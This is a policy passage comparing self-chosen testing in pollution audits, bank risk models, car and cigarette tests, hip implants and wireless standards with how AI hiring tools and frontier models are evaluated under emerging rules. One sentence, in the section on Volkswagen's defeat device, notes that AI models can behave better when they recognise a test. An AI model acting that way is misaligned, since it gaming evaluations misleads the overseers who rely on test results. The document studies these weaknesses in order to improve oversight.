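Public bodies have begun to turn these findings into advice. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published draft voluntary guidance on automated benchmark tests and took comments until 31 March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible tests "are only beginning to emerge".

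In February 2026, CAISI also reported a "preliminary consensus" with its foreign counterparts on automated tests (NIST, 2026). Members of their international network of government AI institutes had met industry representatives in San Diego the previous December. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) followed in July, but it does not cover how to build a test or interpret its results. It also excludes red-teaming and tests designed for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. An evaluator can therefore use it to run an existing benchmark properly but not to decide whether that benchmark is appropriate, which an authority would ask the maker of the hiring tool.

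A NIST draft of August 2026 covers the choice of test but leaves it to the organisation. According to ANSI (2026), the body that coordinates American standards, the draft gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests". The maker of the hiring tool could follow every stage and still choose plain accuracy, although it would have to connect the metric to a stated objective. The Joint Research Centre expects something similar of the European accuracy standard.

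In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Companies therefore cannot train on the questions, as the Arena experiment did, and because NIST holds the data, they cannot choose a convenient set. The programme starts with models that process both images and text, so it does not yet cover hiring software.

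The UK institute's advice is the most specific about effort. The institute wants testers to publish a curve showing how the score changes with the token limit, instead of a single number. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point at which a model stops solving new tasks when given more tokens. A measurement standard could include such a rule without specifying the tasks. The institute's earlier *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) describes how to draw out the full range of a model's abilities.

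In a paper summarised by the European Commission, researchers from the EU's AI Office and the Joint Research Centre treat each kind of evaluation as a curve. Along the curve, more samples or more advanced techniques give more insight but take more time, data and computing power.

The hiring tool shows how quickly the work can grow as a test becomes more precise. The test described earlier needs three recruiters to read 1,000 applications each to find 100 qualified people. At five minutes per reading, that takes 250 hours, and the interval around 80% recall still includes the 75% threshold. Narrowing the interval enough to pass would take about 250 qualified people, which at the same ratio means 2,500 applications and 625 hours. A small software company could reasonably decide that it cannot afford this, and current law and guidance don't specify how large the test has to be.

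## Field experiments and statistical studies of firm-run testing in other industries

The measurement studies show how much a company could gain by choosing its own test, but not how often companies take advantage of this. To find that out, researchers need both a firm's reported result and an independent measurement of the same thing, which they rarely have for AI products. They have both for factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat and for company loans in Germany. New York City's audits of hiring software are closer to AI testing in subject, but the records are much sparser.

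### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and boiler fumes, and reports to the state regulator. The regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, no audit firm may serve a plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that files false reports can lose its certification. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

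Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried a different arrangement together with the regulator. Their sample was 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put about half of the plants (233) under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

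- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, typically ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

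Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old rules. The table shows the share of readings across all pollutants that were within the legal limit.

| | According to the auditors | According to the repeat measurements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| New rules | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The new rules removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance. Differences between audit firms do not explain the drop, because the firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new rules.

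False reports also clustered just below the limit. For soot and other airborne particles, auditors under the old rules placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% there. A regulator with enough reports could spot such a cluster without repeating any measurements. This would not work for hiring tools at present, because each company sets its own threshold and the results have no common one to cluster around.

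Better reports also led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audit visits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit hardly moved, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. This is probably because honest tests seem to have mattered only where the regulator acted on them, and it acted mostly against the worst polluters. It threatened closure or cut off the power in less than 10% of cases where a plant was up to 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times.

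The trial tested the new rules as a package, so the researchers cannot say how much each part contributed, although reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. The surprise checks under the old rules did not cover a fully random sample, since the researchers gave priority to auditors who worked under both systems. A few very dirty plants account for part of the fall in emissions, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings cuts the estimated fall to 0.11 standard deviations. The trial lasted only two years, and the colleges might have started colluding with auditors over a longer period.

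The most important detail for AI is that Gujarat already had measurement standards. Both groups of plants were tested for the same pollutants, with the same procedures and limits, and those under the old rules could choose only their tester. A standard for hiring tools would therefore not guarantee honest results if the maker picks and pays the laboratory, as providers of biometric systems do with notified bodies.

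### How a bank's own forecast sets its capital

A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses. Under Basel II, a set of international rules that Germany introduced in 2007, the bank multiplies each loan by a risk weight and holds capital worth at least 8% of the result. Under the standard approach, the weight for an unsecured loan to a company is normally 100%, so a loan of €100 requires €8 of capital.

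Large banks could apply to use their own models instead. The bank estimates the probability that the borrower will default within a year, and an official formula turns the estimate into a risk weight. An estimate of 0.38% gives a weight of 65%, or about €5.20 of capital per €100 lent. An estimate of 0.54% gives 76%, or about €6.10. A bank that lowers its estimate from 0.54% to 0.38% therefore needs about 90 cents less capital for every €100 it lends.

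Bank supervisors examined each model before approving it, and the bank had to have used the model internally for at least three years. These requirements are much stricter than internal control under the AI Act.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared banks' estimated default probabilities with what happened to the borrowers. They used the German credit register, which covers loans of at least €1.5 million, for 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 German banks in their data, 45 used their own models. These banks moved their loans to the model-based approach portfolio by portfolio, as supervisors approved each model. Meanwhile, they estimated default probabilities for loans still under the standard approach, where the estimates did not affect capital requirements.

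| | Loans whose estimate set the capital | Loans whose estimate did not |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly loan records | 237,985 | 59,000 |
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Share that defaulted | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks' estimates were too low where a low estimate saved them capital, and slightly too high elsewhere. The loans could have differed in other ways, so the researchers also compared estimates for the same borrower in the same year. Estimates used to set capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that weren't. Every bank is supposed to estimate the same probability for a given firm, so this gap is hard to attribute to the borrowers.

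The gap was also proportionally widest for safe borrowers, where the formula is steepest and a lower estimate reduces required capital most. In the quarter of loans that banks rated safest, they estimated a default rate of 0.06%, against an actual rate of 0.53%. In the riskiest quarter, actual defaults were only 1.2 times the estimates. Banks with little capital to spare gave lower estimates than better-capitalised banks for the same firm. The pattern reversed among the best-capitalised banks, so freedom to use their own models did not always lead banks to flattering estimates. Across the whole sample, the banks would have needed about €34.7 billion more capital, or 76% more for the unsecured part of these loans, if the formula had used actual default rates.

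It is unclear whether the banks underestimated risk on purpose. The higher interest rates suggest that they knew the loans were risky, although the researchers had to infer the rates from other data and could do so for only a small part of the sample. However, banks did not lower their estimates for existing loans when a portfolio switched to the new approach, and the error was larger for loans issued after the reform. One innocent explanation is that the bank with the most optimistic model of a firm offers it the best terms and wins its business, so the loans on its books are the ones its model has misjudged. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have played a part and do not accuse the banks of fraud, but the effect on capital is the same whether or not the errors were deliberate.

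### Comparing forecasts with outcomes, and the output floor

The older of regulators' two main checks on these models is to compare forecasts with outcomes. Basel II already required banks to validate their models every year and adjust them if the estimates did not match actual defaults. Yet estimates were too low on average in all five years that Behn and colleagues studied, including during the recovery after the financial crisis.

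A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a portfolio holds 200 loans, the bank estimates a default rate of 0.06%, and the true rate is 0.53%. In 35% of years nobody defaults, as a supervisor would expect from the bank's estimate. In another 37% there is one default, which is only weak evidence that the estimate is too low, because one default would also occur in about one year in nine if the estimate were right. Two or more defaults, which would be a clear warning, occur in only about 28% of years. The researchers found the problem by pooling hundreds of thousands of records, whereas supervisors assessed the models one at a time.

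The second check, the output floor, came with the Basel III reforms of 2017. It limits how far a bank's models can reduce its capital requirement below the standard approach. According to *Output floor*, a policy text from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the British bank regulator, a bank would calculate its total risk-weighted assets with its approved models and again with standard approaches only. It would then use the model result or 72.5% of the standard result, whichever is higher. If the models give €60 billion and the standard approach gives €100 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion, which raises its minimum capital at 8% from €4.8 billion to €5.8 billion.

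The floor does not make the models more accurate. In this example, a bank's models can be badly wrong, but the floor does not affect the bank if they give €80 billion. The floor also applies to the total, so cautious estimates for one group of loans can hide a very low estimate for another, though the reforms separately set minimum values for the default estimates. *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks* reports an older projection by the Basel Committee, the international body behind the rules, that the floor would bind 24% of banks by 2028, up from 6% at the end of 2021. Countries are not applying the floor uniformly. *Basel III*, a report by the consultancy Forvis Mazars, notes that American proposals leave out the 72.5% floor for market risks that banks may still model themselves.

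The Basel output floor has a practical advantage, since a regulator can apply it without proving that any bank's model is wrong. But it works only because the floor can be set at 72.5% of the result from a standard approach. AI regulators have no equivalent figure for a hiring tool or a biology evaluation.

Behn and colleagues doubt that models written by supervisors would have solved the problem, because banks would adapt their lending to those too. They lean towards simpler rules that leave banks less discretion. But the simple categories of Basel I, the earlier rules from 1988, gave banks a reason to pick the riskiest and most profitable loans within each category. Companies could game a crude common test for AI in the same way.

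### Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which has applied since July 2023, lets an employer use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The audit compares how the tool treats groups defined by sex and race, so the law is more specific about the metric than Article 15 of the AI Act, but the law sets no pass mark. An employer whose tool selected one group at 40% of another group's rate could comply by publishing that figure, although it might face a claim under discrimination law.

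The city's rules specify what the audit must report and which data it should use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, notes that the rules leave much of the rest to the auditor, including how to get access to the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that, of 391 employers checked, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their software, so one that posted nothing may use no such tool, may use one it considers exempt, or may be breaking the law. Outsiders cannot tell which, so a missing audit does not prove a violation. The paper's title refers to this problem.

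Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above the four-fifths threshold. The data fit two explanations, that the tools do produce disparities that small or that employers with worse results did not publish them. Disclosure theory predicts that firms will withhold bad results when they could also have an innocent reason for not publishing.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance checks. The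 responsible city department had looked at 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that it had missed, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide on a compliance website.

According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. This weakness in the law was predictable, since the department relied on disclosures to find the employers required to make them. The department has promised improvements, and New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

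This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat or Germany because nobody repeated the audits on the same tools, so the accuracy of the 18 published results is unknown. It mainly shows that a duty to test and publish can fail before test quality becomes an issue.

### How closely these cases resemble AI testing

The studies differ in three respects that affect how much they can tell us about AI.

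| | Who pays the tester | Can anyone observe the outcome later? | How often does someone recheck? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | Yes, by measuring again | Rarely |
| Gujarat, new rules | A central fund | Yes, by measuring again | 20% of readings, at random |
| German bank models | The bank, which runs the models itself | Yes, within a year, though defaults are rare | Yearly validation by the bank |
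| Local Law 144 | The employer | Partly | The city checked 32 companies |
| Hiring tool under the AI Act | The maker, which tests the tool itself | Partly | After a complaint or on the authority's initiative |
| Dangerous-capability tests | The developer | Only if the harm occurs | At the Commission's discretion |

The hiring tool is worse off than the bank model on the second point. A bank eventually learns whether each borrower repaid. An employer learns how the people it hired perform, which gives some indication of the tool's precision, but it never sees how the rejected applicants would have done. Ordinary experience therefore cannot correct the recall figure. The employer could correct it by having recruiters read a random sample of the rejected applications, but the AI Act does not specifically require this.

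For dangerous capabilities, waiting for outcomes is unacceptable. It would also be too slow, because the German study needed several years of loan data and frontier developers replace their models within months. Repeating the test, as the colleges did in Gujarat, is more promising, and the Commission has the legal power to do it for general-purpose models.

Repeating a test to detect false reporting requires a shared procedure, though. The engineering colleges used the same technology and methods as the auditors, so a large and consistent gap between their readings pointed to false reporting. If the UK's AI Security Institute repeated a developer's cyber test with a token limit twenty times higher, it could get a very different result even if the developer had been honest. Until the two sides agree on limits, tools and scoring, a recheck can show that their results differ but not who is responsible.

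The false reports in Gujarat do not show how many AI companies misreport their results. The researchers went there partly because regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable, and an industry that tested honestly would have attracted less attention. Frontier developers also face more public scrutiny than a textile plant does. The German evidence is harder to dismiss, because those were large, closely supervised banks using approved models, and their estimates were still most optimistic where that saved them the most capital.

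## Case histories of test methods that outlived their faults

In Gujarat, the method of measuring pollution was sound, but auditors chosen and paid by the plants reported false results. In other industries the official method itself was poor, and regulators kept it for years after researchers had shown why. Lock-in theory predicts this, though its critics think avoidable errors of this kind are rare. Car fuel tests, cigarette tests and the American rules for hip implants each give the theory some support. By contrast, the European Commission found faults in the security standards for wireless devices before it gave them legal force.

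### The driving cycle behind car fuel figures

For decades European authorities measured the fuel use and exhaust emissions of new cars with the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which combined a city-driving pattern from 1970 with a faster section added around 1990. The car stood on rollers in a laboratory while a driver followed a fixed speed curve for just under 20 minutes, covering 11 km at an average of about 34 km/h. The authorities had defined the metric, the procedure and the temperature range so that two laboratories could compare their results, whereas nobody has yet agreed on such a complete test for hiring tools.

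The cycle was still a poor guide to fuel bills. *From Laboratory to Road* (2014), a report by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, notes that the cycle's designers did not originally mean it to measure average fuel consumption or carbon dioxide (CO2). The EU later used it for both, on showroom labels and in the CO2 targets it set for each manufacturer.

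According to the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *ICCT*, a summary of the 2015 report, the gap between official and real-world CO2 emissions grew from 8% in 2001 to 38% in 2014. CO2 emissions are proportional to fuel use, so the same gap applies to fuel. A car rated at 5 litres per 100 km burns 5.4 litres with an 8% gap and 6.9 with a 38% gap. At 15,000 km a year, the larger gap adds 285 litres to the fuel use implied by the official rating.

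The gap between official and real-world emissions did more harm by growing than by being large, because a constant error would still have let buyers compare cars and officials follow the trend. Official emissions averaged 170 grams per kilometre in 2001, according to the ICCT (2016). A review article, *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe*, puts the 2015 gap at around 40%, or 47.5 grams, which implies an official average of about 119 grams. Official emissions had therefore fallen by 30%. With the gaps added back, emissions fell from about 184 grams to about 166, or roughly 10%. By this rough calculation, about two-thirds of the official improvement did not occur on the road.

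Carmakers could achieve this without breaking any rule. The 2014 report says it is not intended to incriminate them, and that they appeared to be using flexibilities the procedure allowed, such as starting the test with a fully charged battery. The review article attributes only 10–20% to margins in the procedure. It also lists driving style, traffic and the car's equipment, along with side winds, rain and hills, which researchers had tended to neglect.

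Volkswagen's fraud was different because even an accurate driving cycle would not have stopped it. In 2015 American authorities disclosed that the company had installed software in its diesel cars that detected laboratory tests and fully controlled nitrogen oxide emissions only during those tests. An accurate test would likewise not stop AI models from behaving better when they recognise it.

The replacement, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), came from a United Nations working group and has a longer and more varied cycle. CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) reports that the EU applied it to new car types from September 2017 and to all new cars from September 2018. The ICCT had documented the gap by 2014 at the latest, so the old test stayed in use for at least four years after outsiders had published its fault. Switching also added work, because the EU had based its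 2020 CO2 targets on the old cycle and officials had to keep calculating old-style values for cars that had taken the new test.

In 2016 the ICCT forecast that the gap would reach about 50% by 2020 if nothing changed, and about 30% if the WLTP arrived on schedule. After it arrived, the ICCT (2017) wrote that the new procedure was "not a silver bullet" and called for official measurements on the road. Peter Mock of the ICCT warned that the new procedure had its own loopholes and proposed a legal limit on the gap, like the existing limit for air pollutants. The EU had required road tests for nitrogen oxides since 2016.

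The EU did not adopt such a limit for CO2 with the new test. Since 2021, however, new cars have had to carry a device that records fuel used and distance driven, according to the European Environment Agency, and the Commission must monitor the data to make sure that WLTP values stay representative. ICCT's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (2026) is the organisation's first analysis of the gap between official and real-world values based on these devices, and draws on data from about 8 million cars. Researchers no longer need a manufacturer's cooperation to find out whether test results have diverged from emissions on the road.

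### Cigarettes and the open filter holes

The EU limits each cigarette's emissions to 10 mg of tar, 1 mg of nicotine and 10 mg of carbon monoxide. A 2014 directive requires laboratories to measure these emissions by methods from ISO, the international standards organisation. The tobacco industry took part in setting those standards, according to *Filter cigarettes* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its judgment in case C-160/20.

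The ISO method uses a machine to smoke the cigarette. Manufacturers put tiny holes in the filter, which the machine leaves open, so fresh air dilutes the smoke. A smoker's fingers and lips cover many of the holes. Since 2000, Canada has required companies to report results from a stricter procedure known as "Canadian Intense".

| | ISO method | Canadian Intense |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke drawn per puff | 35 ml | 55 ml |
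| Time between puffs | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Filter holes | Open | Fully covered |

The stricter machine draws about three times as much per minute, and air from the holes no longer dilutes the smoke. TabakNee's *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026) puts average real emissions at two to three times the ISO readings. A cigarette rated at 8 mg of tar would give a smoker 16 to 24 mg, well over the limit. TabakNee is a partisan source because it belongs to the Dutch Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation, which has fought the method in court. But it bases its argument on two studies by RIVM, the Dutch public health institute.

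DutchNews.nl (2022) reported a higher figure from RIVM of up to 26 times as much tar with the holes covered. This must refer to brands with very low official readings, because 26 times the legal limit would be 260 mg of tar from less than a gram of tobacco.

In 2018 the foundation and 14 other organisations asked the Dutch product safety authority to enforce the limits with a better test and order offending cigarettes off the market. The authority refused, and the EU's Court of Justice has since issued two judgments in the dispute.

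In February 2022 the Court of Justice upheld the method. The referring court had mentioned studies that cast doubt on it, but the Court of Justice could not consider them because they were published after the legislators adopted the directive in April 2014. This rule makes sense for judging legislators, who cannot know the future. But evidence of a fault usually emerges after legislators have written a test into law, and under this rule such evidence cannot invalidate the law.

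The foundation won on another point. The EU had never published the ISO standards in its Official Journal, so the Court held that they bound cigarette makers but not the general public. A Rotterdam court then ruled that the foundation did not have to accept the ISO method. It also ruled that the method was inconsistent with the directive because it did not account for the part of the filter that smokers block.

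That success lasted until the appeal. On 21 April 2026, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), the Court decided that the foundation could not rely on any other method, because the foundation had been able to read the official ISO texts. The Court also held that the EU must pay to make such standards free for everyone to consult. Free access is welcome, but it awkwardly means that challengers can no longer escape the method by arguing that the standards were unpublished.

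Only the EU institutions can now change the test. The Commission can adapt the measurement methods to scientific progress, according to the French National Committee Against Smoking's *Cigarette emissions* (2026). The European Commission (2026) said in April it intended to propose a revision of the tobacco rules before the end of the year. In November a spokesperson would not confirm that the proposal would come in December, according to Clearing the Air's *Commission declines to confirm December timetable for EU nicotine rules*.

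According to TabakNee, the Dutch authority and health ministry agree in principle that the method is inadequate, so the delay does not come from a lack of evidence. One likely obstacle is that the EU would have to set new limits when it adopted the stricter procedure, because most filter cigarettes on sale would be illegal under the present ones. Any higher limit would look like permission to emit more tar. A committee that replaces an easy AI test with a harder one would face the same problem, because any product that passed the old test might fail the new one.

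The law is more favourable for AI in one respect, because an authority with better evidence about a hiring tool could still rebut a presumption of conformity, whereas the tobacco directive makes its test compulsory.

### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

American law lets most moderate-risk medical devices reach patients once the manufacturer shows that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, without having to prove safety and effectiveness from scratch. Congress created this route, known as 510(k) after a section of the law, in 1976, when it first gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) general control over devices.

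On 5 August 2005 the FDA cleared the ASR hip cup from DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson. The cup is metal, and a metal ball moves against it. According to Innolitics' *K040627* (2005), a copy of the clearance file, DePuy claimed equivalence to devices including its own Pinnacle metal liner and a metal hip system from Wright Medical. The FDA cleared larger sizes in July 2008. DePuy supplied no clinical data for these and relied on similarities in design and material, according to Innolitics' *K080991* (2008).

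The method did not require anyone to look at how the older devices had performed. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2013) traced the comparisons back from the ASR hip and found 95 earlier devices. According to the article, many devices used for comparison have never been assessed for safety and effectiveness, and doctors had stopped using some because of poor results. A manufacturer may also claim equivalence to parts of several products, so it can combine a cup shape from one with a ball size from another, even if no patient has ever had the two together.

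Small differences can also add up. Suppose a reviewer accepts a new implant if its failure rate is at most 10% higher than its predecessor's, a difference too small to notice in most studies. After ten generations, the failure rate could be 2.6 times the original, even though each implant passed its comparison.

The fault became clear in patients. The ASR cup was shallower than most, which made it sensitive to how the surgeon positioned it, and particles of worn metal damaged the surrounding tissue. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DePuy ASR 300 Acetabular Implant, 58 mm* (2010) lists the 2005 and 2008 clearances and gives 5 March 2010 as the start of DePuy's recall. Medtech Insight's *Researchers Push FDA To Raise Standards For Metal-On-Metal Hips* reports that national registries had shown much higher rates of repeat surgery than expected for metal-on-metal hips. In January 2013 researchers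 urged the FDA to require full premarket approval for these hips, which demands evidence of safety and effectiveness. The FDA did so in 2016, about eleven years after it had cleared the ASR. Most other moderate-risk devices can still be cleared by comparison with an older product.

The 510(k) route resembles the EU code's exception for AI models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The code is stricter because it requires a full risk assessment of the earlier model, so a developer cannot build a long chain of untested comparisons. But under either route, the comparison can leave out an important difference, as it did with the ASR. Hospitals could at least count the ASR's repeat operations, whereas no registry would show early on that a model had become better at helping someone make a toxin.

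### Wireless devices without a password

The early history of the EU's security rules for radio equipment resembles that of the AI standards. In October 2021 the Commission required phones, baby monitors, smart watches and other wireless devices to meet cybersecurity rules from 1 August 2024. In August 2022 it asked CEN and CENELEC for harmonised standards, due by 30 September 2023. They then asked for at least nine more months. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2444* (2023) postponed the start of the rules to 1 August 2025, because compliance without standards would be "very cumbersome".

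The Commission received 45 responses to its draft, of which 36 came from industry and two from consumer associations. Some respondents objected that insecure devices were on sale and manufacturers should have to act urgently. Others asked for a longer delay, and some laboratories said they were ready to start testing. According to the explanatory memorandum to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 20.7.2023* (2023), the Commission kept the delay at one year so that the standards would exist before the rules applied. With standards, manufacturers could assess their own products and notified bodies would have a benchmark. However, for another year companies could lawfully sell devices that did not meet the new requirements.

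In 2024, CEN and CENELEC delivered EN 18031, a series of three standards. Commission staff found that all three let a manufacturer offer devices whose users need not set a password. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025) cites all three standards but withholds the presumption of conformity where they are inadequate. Refusing the standards would have left manufacturers with no standard to follow six months before the deadline, and citing them unchanged would have created a presumption of conformity for devices that anyone can log into.

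The table combines that decision with the European Commission's *Guidance on the application of the harmonised standards series EN 18031:2024*.

| Clause | Fault | When the manufacturer gets no presumption | Can it still assess itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords (all three standards) | Users may go without a password | If it allows this | Yes, if it does not use that option |
| Access control for toys and childcare devices | Some permitted methods may rule out control by parents | If it does not ensure control by a parent or guardian | Yes, if it ensures that control |
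| Updates for devices that handle money | None of the listed methods is enough alone to protect financial assets | Always, for this clause | No, it needs a notified body |
| "Rationale" and "guidance" sections (all three standards) | They contain no specifications | These sections never give one | Yes |

The restriction on passwords is easy to satisfy, because a manufacturer only has to ignore one option in the text. The restriction on updates is much more burdensome, because a company that makes a payment device covered by the clause has to pay for an outside assessment, however good the device's design is. According to the guidance, 24 notified bodies had the necessary competence.

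The Commission dealt with these faults before any manufacturer could gain a legal advantage from them. Fixing the car test took years, and the EU has still not fixed the cigarette test. It helped that officials read the text before anyone had built a product line around its legal effect, and that a careful reader could spot the problem without an experiment. The same approach could work for an AI accuracy standard that let the maker of a hiring tool report only plain accuracy, because simple arithmetic exposes that fault. It would work much less well for faults that appear only when someone runs the test, such as a token limit that cuts off the hardest tasks, because a flawed test can look reasonable on paper, as the old driving cycle did.

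### Methods that nobody writes about

Three of these cases are well known because something went wrong, so they do not show how often a poor method persists. A test that officials replace on time does not lead to lawsuits or to medical journal articles tracing its origins. Suppose regulators adopt 100 provisional tests, replace 90 of them on time and keep ten for too long. If researchers and journalists write about nine of the ten failures and only one of the 90 successes, 90% of the published case histories will be about failure, although only 10% of the tests failed.

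The cases can show that a poor method sometimes survives and what kept it in place. Four cases cannot prove that records of real use help bring about change, but they suggest it. Fuel records exposed the faults of the car test, and registries exposed those of the hip implants. The evidence about cigarettes was at least as clear, but it was irrelevant in court because the directive made the test method compulsory.

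A fair comparison also needs cases where regulators replaced provisional methods on schedule. The WLTP is a partial example. In 2016 the ICCT still described its 2017 introduction as a plan, and the EU met that date. But the test cycle it replaced had never been provisional, and that cycle's fault had been public for years.

The radio rules come closer. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/339* (2026) repealed them with effect from 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act, which contains all their requirements, applies in full. The rules, which give the restricted standards their purpose, will have applied for about 28 months by then. The Commission fixed the end date almost two years in advance and tied it to an already adopted law, which makes a quiet extension harder. But the date is still a year away, and the EU has postponed these rules once before.

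## Signs of lock-in in AI rules, and the safeguards against it

The poor test methods for cars, cigarettes and hip implants each survived for a decade or more. The oldest AI policies that rely on company-chosen tests date from 2023, so it is too early to know whether any of those tests will stay in use despite its faults. But we can already trace a provision from a company's policy into public rules and see which parts of the law would make it hard to change.

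### Capability thresholds from 2023 to 2027

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, combined capability thresholds with a promise to pause if its safeguards fell short. In May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, adopted the same design at an international summit in Seoul when they agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Others joined later. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless it mitigated them, in the wording reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*. According to the UK government, companies would take input on the thresholds from trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate".

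| Date | Document | Who sets the threshold | What happens if safeguards cannot keep the risk acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's first policy | Anthropic | Anthropic pauses development and deployment |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | The company, with outside input "as appropriate" | In the most extreme cases, the company will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" |
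| July 2025 | EU code of practice | The signatory, which must justify measurable tiers | The signatory should not proceed, but it judges acceptability itself |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect | The developer | Whatever the developer's own framework promises |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's version 3.0 | Anthropic | Anthropic delays a highly capable model only if it has a clear lead or its competitors are also careful |
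| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | The developer | Whatever the developer's own framework promises |

The company sets the threshold in every row. The promise to stop has weakened since Seoul, most clearly in Anthropic's policy and in New York, where lawmakers dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

A voluntary promise can become stricter when officials turn it into a rule, as happened with outside evaluation. In Seoul the companies promised to consider the results of independent evaluators "as appropriate", and Anthropic's current policy uses the same phrase. The EU code makes outside evaluation the default and lists the exceptions.

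The dates are consistent with the idea spreading from companies to governments, but they do not prove that governments copied the companies. METR proposed the idea before Anthropic adopted it, so companies and governments may have drawn on the same source. Thresholds that companies set for themselves may also have survived because nobody had a better option. None of these documents contains a figure for how much help with a biological weapon is too much, and a legislature that wanted one in 2025 would have had little science to base it on.

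The European draft standard on risk management, which covers the hiring tool, also lets the provider set the acceptable level of risk. If the Commission cites the standard in that form, the provider's own choice of acceptable risk will carry a presumption of conformity, which it does not have under the code.

So far, the code's rules on management have become the most fixed. In October 2026 the European Commission published a legal analysis of the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for risk. The analysis interprets this voluntary text much as a court interprets a statute, by its ordinary meaning, context and purpose, and in light of general principles of EU law such as proportionality. It ends with priorities for companies and a detailed checklist. A company that has organised its risk staff around that checklist will not want to reorganise them for a later standard. The checklist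 covers roles, not tests, so a company can satisfy it whichever biology evaluation it uses.

### No standard yet for general-purpose models

The next step would be a harmonised standard for general-purpose models, but the Commission had not requested one by October 2026. The AI Act requires it to issue requests "without undue delay", but for model providers' duties only "as applicable" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). In November 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission would first use the code as a testing ground, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030.

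JTC 21 does not seem to have started work on general-purpose models on its own initiative. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from July, lists no project on them among the committee's main work. The international AI committee has 48 standards in preparation. Its main projects include a series on testing AI and guidance on the risks of generative AI, but none of their titles mentions dangerous capabilities.

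Starting later has a clear advantage, because a standard written in 2025 would have fixed tests that developers have since replaced. But a provider may rely on the code until a standard exists. EU standards take six years on average, and the Commission hopes to cut this to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). If the Commission requested a standard at the start of 2027, it would arrive in about 2031 at the faster pace and 2033 at the current one.

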